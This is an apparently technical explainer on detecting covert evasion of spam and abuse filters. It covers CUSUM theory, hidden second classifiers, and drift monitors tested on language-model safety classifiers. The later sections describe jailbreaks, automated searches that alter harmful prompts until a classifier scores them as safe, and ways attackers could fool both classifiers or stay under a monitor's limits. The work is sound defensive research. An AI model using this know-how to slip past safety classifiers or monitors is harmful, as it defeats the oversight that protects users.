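In the classical theory, if a change has a fixed size, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of days to a CUSUM's detection delay. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that this no longer holds if the attacker responds to a lower false-alarm rate by making a smaller change.

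They treat the data as a continuous random path whose average slope changes by μ. For a CUSUM tuned to exactly that change, with a threshold b on its log-likelihood ratio, the formulas are

mean time to a false alarm = 2(eᵇ − b − 1)/μ²

mean delay = 2(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)/μ²

The table applies these to the running example. The chart detects only falls and has a false alarm every 930 days. μ is the daily fall, measured in standard deviations.

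| Fall in flags per day | Average delay | Flags lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 10 days | 3,500 |
| 170 | 31 days | 5,200 |
| 34 | 234 days | 8,000 |
| 10 | 552 days | 5,500 |

At ten flags a day, the average detection delay is more than half the time between false alarms, so an alarm is only weak evidence of evasion. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to the false-alarm interval. Attackers achieve this by shrinking the change at least as fast as one over the square root of that interval.

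But a very small evasion also gains the attackers very little. On average, they can remove at most about 8,000 flags before the alarm, by removing a little under 40 a day for seven months. If attack volume is constant, that adds 8,000 misses to the roughly 43,000 the filter would normally have in that time. Ramtin and colleagues show that this maximum grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval, so an operator who wanted to halve it would have to accept four times as many false alarms.

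These figures are somewhat optimistic for the operator, because they assume a chart tuned to whatever fall the attackers choose. With the usual settings, the operator could lose up to nearly 15,000 flags by Siegmund's approximation, at about 45 a day over 11 months. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extend the theory to separate observations such as daily counts, and again find that covert attackers can make the delay proportional to the false-alarm interval. Both papers study a change that stays the same size once it begins. A decline that slowly deepens eventually becomes easier to detect, as the alarm around day 35 shows.

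An operator who doesn't know how large the change will be can design for the hardest change worth detecting. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, assume that the data after the change follow an unknown distribution from a known family, and that one distribution in the family is, in a precise sense, the hardest to detect. An algorithm designed for that distribution keeps the worst average detection delay across the family close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare.

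If the filter's operator decides that any fall of 170 or more flags a day matters, the least favourable case is a fall of exactly 170, and the best CUSUM has k = 0.25. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller falls, such as 100, and a covert attacker would aim for one of those. The operator therefore has to choose the smallest fall the guarantee covers by deciding how many extra misses are tolerable.

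Lubenia and Banerjee's algorithm can also switch between several ways of observing the process while limiting how often it uses each one before the change. This could suit an operator who can read the flag count every day but can run a more expensive check only occasionally.

### Keeping the settings private

Most of these analyses assume the attacker knows exactly how the chart works. Kloft and Laskov justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its workings are public. They add that an attacker who can observe the same network traffic can estimate the detector's centre fairly well.

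Someone attacking a filter can usually observe whether their own items pass, but not the total number of flags, its normal variation or the chart's limits. An attacker who has to guess the allowance will either risk an alarm or leave a wide margin and evade less. The operator can easily preserve this advantage by not publishing daily flag counts or chart settings. An insider could still reveal them, and attackers might infer something about them from how quickly the operator responds to each change.

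Choosing the threshold at random offers some protection even if the attacker learns the method. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, model a defender who draws a new threshold from a fixed set at the start of each period. The attacker knows the set and can work out the probability of each threshold, but doesn't know which one is in force. An attack that would escape detection only under the loosest threshold is therefore risky, because the attacker gains nothing if detected. The defender chooses the probabilities to minimise the combined loss from false alarms and undetected attacks. Umsonst and colleagues give the exact condition under which random choice is part of the best strategy. If that condition isn't met, the defender should keep to a single threshold.

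For example, an operator could choose at random each month, with equal chances, between a CUSUM threshold that gives a false alarm about every 100 days and one that gives a false alarm about every 1,000 days. The operator would then have a false alarm about every 180 days. Attackers who wanted to avoid setting off an alarm in any month would have to keep the chart below the tighter threshold.

Umsonst and colleagues assume that the attack finishes before the threshold changes again. An evasion lasting months would span several threshold changes, which should make detection more likely, provided the operator doesn't reset the sum to zero at each one.

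Defenders can also adjust the threshold to the expected damage. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats the choice of threshold as a game between attacker and defender. In its simulations, the defender lost less with a threshold that changed over time than with a fixed one, especially when the damage from a successful attack varied. A payment company might accept more false alarms during a holiday sale, when fraud would cost it the most.

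A separate monitor can hinder attackers even when they know its settings, because an attack built to fool one model may not fool another. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) report cases where attacks that worked on a malware classifier did not work well on the drift detector beside it.

### Attackers who don't know about the chart

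Most attackers, however, have probably never thought about the chart. A spammer who finds a wording that works wants to send as much as possible before the filter's operator reacts, and has no reason to hold back to keep the flag count within the chart's limits. Even a spammer who knew about the chart couldn't control what other spammers do. If one group finds a trick and everyone copies it within days, the flag count falls sharply, and the ordinary run lengths are a fair guide to how soon the chart will signal.

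Kloft and Laskov, Urbina and colleagues, and Ramtin and colleagues all assume a coordinated attacker in order to find the worst case, so their analyses don't show how common such attackers are. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of the traffic to a busy site could be prohibitively expensive. That is less reassuring for a chart of flags, because in the running example attacks make up only 0.2% of traffic but caught attacks make up 26.5% of flags. A single group can also dominate the attacks, as Storm-1152 apparently did among fraudulent sign-ups at Microsoft.

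Additions leave the flag count unchanged whether or not the attackers know about the chart, and the count can also decline slowly without anyone planning it. Suppose 20 unconnected groups each account for 90 of the 1,800 caught attacks, and every nine days one of them finds its own way past the filter. Each switch is abrupt but removes only 90 flags, a quarter of a standard deviation on the chart of all traffic. Together they reduce the flag count by an average of ten a day, the same rate as in the deliberate slow decline. A smoothed baseline absorbs either decline. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would alarm after about four of the 20 groups had switched.

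## What can be watched besides the flag rate when there are no labels?

Evasion and doubled attack volume can together leave the flag count almost unchanged, but the new attacks may still alter something else the operator can measure. The filter gives every item a score, and the flag count records only how many scores are above the threshold. An operator can also chart how the scores are distributed, how many items fall close to the threshold, or how often a second classifier disagrees with the filter. Some methods estimate the filter's accuracy. None of this requires labels for new traffic, but each signal responds only to certain kinds of evasion.

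### The distribution of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart two sets of scores are. For any score s, let F₀(s) be the share of items in the reference data that score s or less, and F₁(s) the same share in the new data. The statistic is the largest difference between the two at any score:

D = the maximum over s of |F₁(s) − F₀(s)|

If 70% of last month's items scored 0.1 or less but only 65% of today's do, D is at least 0.05. The flag rate is one minus the value of F at the filter's threshold, so D is at least as large as any change in the flag rate, and it also covers changes in F at every other score.

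The test is weak against rare attacks because it covers every score. For two samples of n items each, the usual test reports a change at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n), which is 0.0019 for a million items. In the running example, 900 attacks move from above the threshold to below it, which changes F there by 0.0009. The test would usually miss this, although a direct comparison of the two days' flag counts would show a fall of nearly eight binomial standard deviations. The test misses it because the limit on D has to allow for random variation in the middle of the distribution, which is about six times as large as the variation in the number of flags. Because attacks make up 0.2% of traffic, no change in their scores can shift F by more than 0.002.

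Comparing only the high scores makes evasion easier to detect. Suppose 20,000 items a day score above some level well below the threshold, including the 6,790 that the filter flags. If the 900 evasive attacks score between that level and the threshold, D among these items is 0.045, more than three times the limit of 0.0136. When attack volume also doubles, D is still about 0.03 if the extra misses fall in the same range. But if the new attacks score as low as ordinary benign items, the high scores look the same as before.

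Like binomial limits on the flag rate, these limits assume independent items, so they are too narrow for real traffic. It makes more sense to chart D itself and set its limits from past days.

Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, monitored a classifier's confidence in the label it chose. They left one class out of the training data, such as one of the ten handwritten digits, and then mixed it into the test stream. In an example with small photographs, the distribution of confidence barely changed when the new class made up 4% of the stream, and the monitor began to detect it at 7%. In the running example, 7% of traffic would be 70,000 items, which is 35 times the number of attacks. Larger samples would reveal smaller shares, but an unfamiliar class is also easier to detect than an attacker who is trying to get a particular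 score.

Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated 100 values from an unchanging process and repeated a 5% test after each value from the 20th on. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of runs. If each test had used a separate sample, the figure would be over 98%. To address this, they used a change-point model. After each new value, the model splits the record at every possible date, finds the split with the largest difference between the two sides, and compares that difference with a limit that rises over time, keeping the chance of a false alarm the same at each step.

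### Items near the decision boundary

Attackers who stop at the first variation that passes will often end up just below the threshold, so an unusual number of items there may be a sign of evasion. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) presents a detector based on this idea, called MD3. It tracks margin density, the share of items that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain.

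MD3 tracks the density of items in the region where the classifier is uncertain. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can, this region is the gap around the boundary. For other classifiers, MD3 uses an ensemble of models that each learn from a different subset of the features, and it counts an item as uncertain when their votes are split. MD3 signals drift when the density rises or falls too many standard deviations from its value in the training data. It ignores changes far from the boundary, which seldom affect the classifier's decisions, and so avoids many of the false alarms that monitors of the raw features raise.

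Suppose 10,000 items normally score just below the threshold each day. If attack volume doubles and the 2,000 extra misses all land there, the count rises by 20% while the flag count stays flat. But if the attackers keep searching until their items score well below the threshold, the count near the threshold doesn't change.

If attackers imitate benign items in a few important features, the models in an ensemble that use other features still vote to flag the item, and it falls in the uncertain region. If they imitate most features at once, nearly all the models vote to pass it.

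MD3 performed about as well as fully labelled monitoring in its developers' tests on ordinary drift. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues found those results adequate but objected that the method apparently includes nothing to control false alarms when used continuously. MD3 had a worse problem when Sethi and Kantardzic tested it against attackers who deliberately avoided the uncertain region.

### A second classifier that attackers cannot probe

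A second classifier can judge every item without revealing its verdicts to outsiders. Attackers who probe the filter then can't easily check whether they have also evaded the second classifier, and an attack that evades only the filter produces a disagreement between the two.

Disagreement between two classifiers can reveal adaptation only if they have different weaknesses. Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 paper describes an earlier spam filter that used agreement among an ensemble's models as its signal. The operators still had to check labelled samples from time to time, because a change that fooled most of the models would have left agreement high.

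Suppose the operator in the running example adds a hidden classifier with the same 90% detection rate and 0.5% false-positive rate as the filter, and the two classifiers make errors independently. The attackers then evade the filter, but the hidden classifier still catches 90% of attacks.

| | Flag count | Flagged only by the hidden classifier | All disagreements | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 6,790 | 5,145 | 10,290 | 200 |
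| (a) Half of the caught attacks now evade | 5,890 | 5,955 | 11,010 | 1,100 |
| (b) The same evasion, and attack volume doubles | 6,780 | 6,935 | 12,070 | 2,200 |
| (c) Half of the attackers give up | 5,895 | 5,060 | 10,120 | 100 |

Disagreement between the filter and the hidden classifier distinguishes attackers who evade the filter from attackers who leave. It rises most when attack volume also increases, so that the evasion doesn't show in the flag count. It would also reveal new attacks added to the existing ones. If 1,000 well-disguised new attacks a day fooled the filter but not the hidden classifier, the number that only the hidden classifier flags would rise by about 890.

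That number is better to chart than all disagreements. If both counts normally vary by 5%, the evasion without extra volume raises that number by about three standard deviations and all disagreements by 1.4. But neither count rises if the evading attacks also get past the hidden classifier.

#### How Predict-Detect works

Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system tries to create this independence by giving the two classifiers different features. It ranks the features by how well they separate attacks from benign items in the training data, then assigns them alternately so both classifiers get a fair share of the useful ones. Each classifier receives a fixed default value in place of each of the other's features. The predicting classifier makes every decision users see, and the detecting classifier stays hidden.

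Their argument for holding features back is that a filter that uses every feature reveals them all to attackers. Suppose benign items have the value 1 on two features and attacks have 0 on both. If the filter checks both features, attackers who probe it will learn to send items with 1 on both, which are identical to benign items. If it checks only the first, they learn to change only that one. Probing can't show them that the second matters, because the filter's decision doesn't depend on it.

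The monitor tracks an EWMA of the disagreement rate, counting each item as 1 if the classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree. Each new item has a weight of 1/N, or 0.2% with N = 500. To set a baseline, the system trains both classifiers on nine tenths of the training data and measures how often they disagree on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the ten rates, and raises an alarm when the EWMA is more than three standard deviations from the mean. After an alarm, reviewers label the next N items. If accuracy on these items has fallen significantly, the system retrains both classifiers. Otherwise, it treats the alarm as false.

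#### The simulated attacks

The simulated attackers first probe the predicting classifier, then train their own ensemble on the results. They discard any attack with a confidence below 80%, which keeps the attacks out of the filter's uncertain region.

Sethi and Kantardzic ran these attacks on an artificial dataset and three real ones, which covered mouse movements by people and bots, phishing web pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. Each stream had 20,000 items, half of them malicious. Probes made up 5% of the malicious items from item 1,000 on, and every malicious item was an evasive attack from item 10,000 on. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the whole stream for a classifier left unchanged, for three monitors that triggered retraining, and for a monitor that received every label immediately.

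| Dataset | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same feature split | Predict-Detect, new feature split | Every item labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Phishing pages | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

MD3 raised no alarm on any of the four attacks. Predict-Detect detected all four and used labels for 2.5% to 5% of the stream. One batch of 500 labels is 2.5% of 20,000 items, so the figures above 2.5% come from false alarms.

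In a longer test, the attackers probed and evaded the filter five times, and it was retrained after each attack. MD3 detected two of the five attacks on phishing pages and digits and none on the other datasets. Predict-Detect detected all five on every dataset. When it split the features anew after each attack, its average accuracy was 93.9% using 5% of the labels, compared with 95.8% for full labelling. When it kept the same split, its accuracy was 92.2% and it needed 5% to 7% of the labels. A new split gives better classifiers but moves some hidden features into the public classifier, where a patient attacker could learn about them over several rounds.

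Hiding features reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the security datasets that Sethi and Kantardzic examined. When they split the features into two halves, the weaker half gave 95.9% accuracy on a spam dataset, compared with 96.2% for all the features. On phishing pages, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.1%, roughly doubling the errors. Hiding only a tenth of the features still allowed detection but caused more false alarms on two datasets, so they suggest hiding between a quarter and a half.

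These results are strong evidence that an attacker can evade a monitor of the filter's own uncertainty and still cause disagreement with a classifier that uses other features. They are weaker evidence of how well the signal works when attacks are rare, because half of all items changed at once in the main tests, whereas attacks are 0.2% of traffic in the running example. Sethi and Kantardzic also ran streams with as few as 5% malicious items, mainly to test which items to label after an alarm. Reviewers labelled 25 of 500 items. When the system chose up to half of these from items on which the classifiers disagreed, 48% of the labelled items were malicious, compared with 4% when it chose at random.

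The simulated attackers also learn mostly by probing, but a real attacker may have thousands of legitimate items to copy. An attack that alters one of them as little as possible could have normal values for the hidden features too. Hidden features that are hard to copy, such as the age of an account, offer more protection.

Later research suggests that the choice of second classifier matters a lot. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, examined Detectron, which trains a new classifier to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree as much as possible on new data. On data from a US health survey, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts when it had the most data, but 60% of its alarms were false. Even after a harmless shift, Detectron can often find a classifier that fits the old data and disagrees about the new.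 A fixed hidden classifier should be less prone to these false alarms, since its training doesn't reward disagreement.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple way to estimate accuracy, which they call average thresholded confidence. It takes two steps:

1. On labelled reference data, find the confidence level at which the share of items below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of items, and 10% of items have a confidence below 0.7, the level is 0.7.
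2. On new data, use the share of items below that level as the estimated error rate. If 16% are now below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

The method requires only that the share of low-confidence items stay equal to the share of wrong ones as the data change, even if they aren't the same items. In tests on image and text classifiers, it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. For photographs collected in the same way as the originals, one version's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Its average error rose to between 7 and 18 points when familiar categories contained new kinds of animal or object. A method that used the disagreement between two models trained on the same data was off by 21 to 30 points.

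Of these tests, the one with new kinds of item within an old category is probably the most like a new method of attack. Even the smaller error is too large for a filter, whose overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 points when half of the caught attacks start to evade it. The estimate changes only if the evasive attacks also receive low confidence, so attackers who discard their less confident successes, as Sethi and Kantardzic's do, would not change it.

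Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as they separate items with large errors from the rest. They use labelled data to choose the level above which a predicted error counts as high, then track the share of new items above that level. This extends a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which needs labels for the new data. Both methods use confidence limits that stay valid however often the operator checks them, so they bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

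In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Another test used US census data, with models trained on each state's 2014 data and applied to other states and years. There the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

The guarantee on false alarms depends on the share of items that the monitor wrongly marks as high-error not rising above its level in the reference data. In Amoukou and colleagues' tests, this condition held only about half the time, though the excess was often less than 0.01. That is small for their datasets, but 0.01 of the traffic in the running example is 10,000 items, five times the number of attacks.

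No similar guarantee covers missed shifts. The monitor's lower bound on the error rate leaves out every error to which the second model gives a low score. The second model is trained on mistakes that reviewers have already found, so it could easily give a new evasion a low score.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that these weaknesses can't all be removed. Even an operator who knows everything about the labelled reference data and the exact distribution of the new items can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those items only with a further assumption that fixes how likely each kind of item is to be an attack. Without that assumption, the same items could have different labels.

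Suppose the filter passes 10,000 messages of a certain kind each day, and labelled data show that 1% of them are attacks. The number of such messages then doubles. If the new messages are like the old ones, missed attacks rise from 100 to 200 a day. If the new messages are all attacks that copy the benign ones, missed attacks rise to 10,100. Every unlabelled measurement is the same in both cases, so no method can tell them apart without new labels.

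An operator could work out the classifier's error rate from unlabeled data under either of two common assumptions. The first is that the mix of items changes but each kind is as likely to be an attack as before. The second, called prior probability shift, is that only the share of attacks changes. Garg and colleagues give an example where the two assumptions imply different error rates for the same data, so the operator would have to know which one holds. Neither holds when attackers rewrite their attacks to look like benign items.

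The argument is simplest for perfect imitation. Let B be the distribution of benign items over everything the operator measures, E the distribution of evasive attacks, and ε the share of traffic that these attacks make up. If the rest of the traffic is benign, the operator observes the mixture

(1 − ε)B + εE

If E equals B, the mixture equals B for every value of ε. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a margin density, a hidden classifier that uses the same measurements, or any more sophisticated method would therefore give the same result with a thousand evasive attacks as with none. If the evasive attacks replaced old ones, the flag count would still fall, just as it does when attackers leave.

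Most evasion is probably less perfect, because an attack still has to achieve something. A fraudulent message may need to contain a link, and a thief with a stolen card has to pay someone. These requirements can leave a trace, which is more useful when fewer benign items share it. Suppose the 900 evasive attacks all use one link-shortening service. If 1,000 benign items a day normally use it, the count nearly doubles, but if 100,000 do, the count rises by only 0.9%, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation of 5%. An operator who doesn't know which trace to look for also has to chart many features, which produces more false alarms.

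If attackers make their items match benign ones in every feature, retraining doesn't help, because those features no longer separate the two classes. Sethi and Kantardzic, following earlier researchers, call this data nullification. The operator then has to measure something new, such as which account eventually receives the money.

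## How well have these monitors done in tests on language-model safety classifiers?

Two studies from 2026 tested drift monitors on language-model safety classifiers, which read a user's prompt, and sometimes the model's reply, and score how likely the text is to be harmful. The monitors' detection rates look high, but the studies mostly fed large numbers of harmful prompts into a stream and checked whether the monitor raised an alarm. Only one small experiment used attacks that had already gotten past the classifier, and the monitor nearly always failed to detect them.

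### A sudden change in the scores

Leong tested four safety classifiers in a single-author preprint, whose current version makes nineteen corrections to the previous one. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that score text but can't write it. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are roughly a hundred times larger and are built on models that generate text.

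Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five sets:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- known jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to make a model ignore its safety training
- harmful prompts that an automated search had altered to fool DeBERTa

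The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the monitor's alarm limit from 50 harmless streams, then ran every combination of classifier and prompt set 40 times, for a total of 800 runs instead of the 3,600 originally planned. Each run had a separate harmless stream as a control, and counted as a detection only if the monitor alarmed after the change and did not alarm on the control.

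By that standard the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With the 100-score window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change. The monitor raised an alarm on every changed stream, and the other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the control. The success rate therefore mostly reflects how often the monitor raised false alarms. It gives little idea of how small a change the monitor can detect, because every prompt after the 500th came from the new set.

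Leong describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Nearly all the earlier prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so an alarm could mean only that the stream now contained a larger share of harmful prompts. If the classifier recognised many of the later prompts as harmful, its flag rate would also have jumped, and a plain Shewhart chart of flags would probably have detected the change.

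Some of the changes weren't harmful. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers scored only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor usually raised an alarm anyway. In the paraphrased set, about 14–20% of the examples that Leong reviewed were refusals by the paraphrasing model.

The delay also depended on the classifier. Llama Guard's monitor took 70 prompts on average to detect paraphrases and 28 to detect the altered prompts, while DeBERTa's took 28 and 37, respectively. An operator who changes classifiers can't assume the old monitor's delays still apply.

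### Attacks mixed into harmless traffic

A second experiment is closer to the running example because attacks made up only part of the stream. Leong simulated streams of 5,000 items with mixing rates from 4% to 30% and compared the windowed test with a CUSUM (k = 0.5) and an EWMA (λ = 0.05). The table gives the lowest mixing rate at which each monitor alarmed in at least 80% of the streams that contained attacks.

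| Monitor | Lowest mixing rate | Delay at that rate | Delay at 12% mixing | False alarms on clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 100 scores | 20% | 365 items | 1,421 items | 8% |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 items | 88 items | 6% |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 items | 97 items | 4% |

The theory predicts this ranking. At a mixing rate of 4%, a window of 100 scores contains about four attacks, which barely change the distribution, but a CUSUM or an EWMA can accumulate evidence over hundreds of items. The CUSUM alarmed after about 37 attacks at 4% and 11 at 12%. At 12%, the windowed test alarmed in only 55% of the attack streams. The CUSUM and EWMA may also detect rarer attacks, since 4% was the lowest rate tested.

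The set-up favoured the monitors in several ways. Every monitor started when the attack began. The attack scores came from a normal distribution that Leong fitted to DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts and cut off at the ends of the scale. Those scores were higher than the scores of harmless prompts, so the simulated classifier at least partly separated the two. The test used only 20 attack streams for each mixing rate, and the three monitors had somewhat different false-alarm rates.

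The scale of the tests is also far from that of a large service. In the running example of a million items a day, a mixing rate of 4% would mean 40,000 new attacks a day, twenty times the usual number of attacks. A million items make up 200 streams of 5,000, so a 6% chance of a false alarm per stream would produce about 12 false alarms a day. An operator could make these rare by raising the CUSUM's threshold, probably with a modest increase in detection delay, but Leong didn't measure the delay at such settings.

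In one of the withdrawn results, a betting test that Leong tried appeared to outperform the windowed test, but only because it had a larger baseline. The betting test keeps a notional stake that grows when new scores don't fit the baseline, and it raises an alarm when the stake is large enough. When attacks rose gradually to 30% of the stream, it detected them in all ten streams, compared with four for the windowed test. But the betting test had a baseline of 500 scores and the windowed test only 100. With the same 500 scores, the windowed test also detected the attacks in all ten streams, after 72 items on average compared with 123 for the betting test.

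### Varied harmless traffic

People ask language models for code, stories, advice and much else, and a classifier may score these kinds of text differently even when all of them are harmless. Leong combined prompts from five sources to see how this variety affects false alarms. A windowed test that raised false alarms on 4.3% of streams with uniform traffic raised them on 23.4% with the mixture. Resetting its limits using a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

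In two runs of nominally the same experiment, the CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to about 100% in one but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong did not reconcile these results and does not claim that the CUSUM works on varied traffic. For now, its good results at low mixing rates therefore apply only to traffic similar to what the operator calibrated it on.

The worse result is plausible, because the CUSUM would raise an alarm again after every reset if ordinary scores averaged more than the allowance above the baseline.

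Even this mixture probably varied less than real traffic. Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the mixture contained almost none of the classifier's false positives. In the running example, false positives make up nearly three quarters of all flags, and changes in their number account for much of the normal variation on the chart. The mixture also had 3,768 prompts instead of the planned 5,000 or more, and only about 2% of those 3,768 were requests for code.

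### Attacks that had already fooled the classifier

The experiment most relevant to adaptation is also one of the smallest. Leong used an automated search to alter 22 harmful prompts until DeBERTa scored them as safe, then added them to streams of harmless prompts. The monitor tracking DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

DeBERTa gave the intact prompts scores of about 0.01, similar to those of ordinary harmless prompts, so its score distribution hardly changed. The software's 1,000-character limit removed the alterations from four other prompts, and DeBERTa recognised those as harmful.

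The same 22 prompts moved Llama Guard's scores in the opposite direction. Their scores averaged 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts, and a monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. All the runs reused the same few prompts, so neither count is a reliable estimate of a detection rate. Still, the difference between the two classifiers supports using a hidden second classifier, because the alterations concealed the harm only from the classifier that the search targeted.

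The test added attacks to streams that had contained none, so the classifier's flag count could not fall. If these prompts had instead replaced attacks that DeBERTa used to catch, a chart of flag counts might have detected the drop, even though the score monitor missed the new prompts.

#### Comparing two classifiers' scores

Leong then measured disagreement on individual prompts, using a larger set of 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe. A prompt raised an alarm if the gap between DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's score was larger than for 95% of unaltered inputs. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, 37 of the 49 prompts raised an alarm (75.5%). With Text-Moderation, 46 did (93.9%), and using both brought the total to 48. Adding random text of the same length, instead of text chosen by the search, raised an alarm with Llama Guard 12.2% of the time.

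Text-Moderation did best even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa and learned from the same public dataset. This seems to conflict with Sethi and Kantardzic's approach of giving the two classifiers different features, but the attackers were different. The automated search exploited fine details of one model, which even a similar model may not share. A human attacker who finds a more innocent way to phrase a request might well fool both. Leong has little evidence on that kind of attack, because a language model that rewrote 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, with DeBERTa's score as feedback, got only one past DeBERTa.

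The alarm level would also need to be much stricter on real traffic. If 5% of benign items exceeded it, the operator in the running example would get about 50,000 disagreements a day. If half of the caught attacks then started to evade the filter, Text-Moderation's 93.9% rate would add about 845 more. If the daily count normally varies by 5%, or about 2,500, that increase is a third of a standard deviation.

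GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, gave fewer false alarms. It recognised 41 of the 49 altered prompts as harmful (83.7%) and wrongly marked 7 of 1,000 benign ones. On a million items a day, this would produce at most about 7,000 false disagreements, and the same evasion would add about 750, or just over two standard deviations. At Leong's estimate of $0.033 per thousand calls, the checks would cost $33 a day. The detection rate was lower in Spanish, at 63.3%. Leong withdrew the results for several newer models because the script had cut off the prompts, so the harmful and harmless sets no longer differed as intended.

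The number of disagreements also can't measure how many attacks arrive, because the classifiers usually agree when neither is fooled. In another test, two language models disagreed enough to raise an alarm on only one of 50 harmful prompts, because both usually recognised the harm.

An attacker who has full access to both classifiers can search for prompts that fool them both. Such a search fooled two versions of DeBERTa on six of the 13 prompts that both had recognised at first. When the attacker also tried to keep the two scores close, the search failed to get past the target on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of models but on only 3 of 10 with another. The protection therefore comes mostly from denying attackers access to the second classifier.

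#### When the second classifier returns nothing

A second classifier can fail silently if it is a reasoning model and its output limit is too low. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and operators may cap the total length to save money. With a cap of 16 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), three such models returned no score for any of 100 prompts, because the hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens. With a cap of 500, they returned valid scores for at least 99.

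An intermediate cap could be worse, because most harmless items would still get a score. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to answer half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but 117 to answer half of the altered harmful ones. With a cap of 80, it would answer nearly all of the harmless prompts but, in Leong's measurements, answered only 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. If the operator's software treated an empty reply as a verdict of "safe", it would lose the second classifier's check mainly on attacks. Charting the share of empty replies would be an easy safeguard.

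### Charting the classifier's probable errors

Sandoval and Topcu use the classifier's own internal numbers instead of adding another classifier. When a model reads an item, it computes thousands of these numbers before it produces a verdict, and some contain information about harm that the verdict doesn't reflect. Sandoval and Topcu train a probe, a simple statistical model that takes the numbers as input, to estimate the probability that the verdict is wrong. They use one probe for passed items, where the only possible error is a miss, and another for blocked items, where the only possible error is a false positive.

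The monitor counts how many recent verdicts look doubtful. For each of the two groups, it counts the items whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50% and, separately, those below 95%. A CUSUM-type test on each count adds up the evidence that doubtful verdicts have become more common than in a clean reference period. The operator needs labelled examples to train the probes, but not to run the monitor.

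For the main test, Sandoval and Topcu excluded ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probes' training. They then mixed one category at a time into traffic that Llama Guard 3 was filtering. Each stream started with 2,000 clean items. Over the next 19,000, the attack rate, meaning the chance that an arriving item came from the injected category, rose steadily from zero to 30%. Some of the injected items were harmless.

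| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack rate at the alarm | False alarms on clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the internal state | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

By the time the attack rate reached 11.5%, about 7,300 items had arrived since the clean period, some 420 of them from the campaign. The score monitor needed about 1,200 more items than the probes to raise an alarm. It isn't clear that the probes performed better, since they also raised more false alarms, and the score monitor might have alarmed as early if its limit had been loose enough to produce as many. Both were nominally allowed false alarms on 30% of clean streams, but the score monitor raised none. All 90 clean streams were variations on a single one, so both false-alarm rates are less certain than they would be with 90 independent streams.

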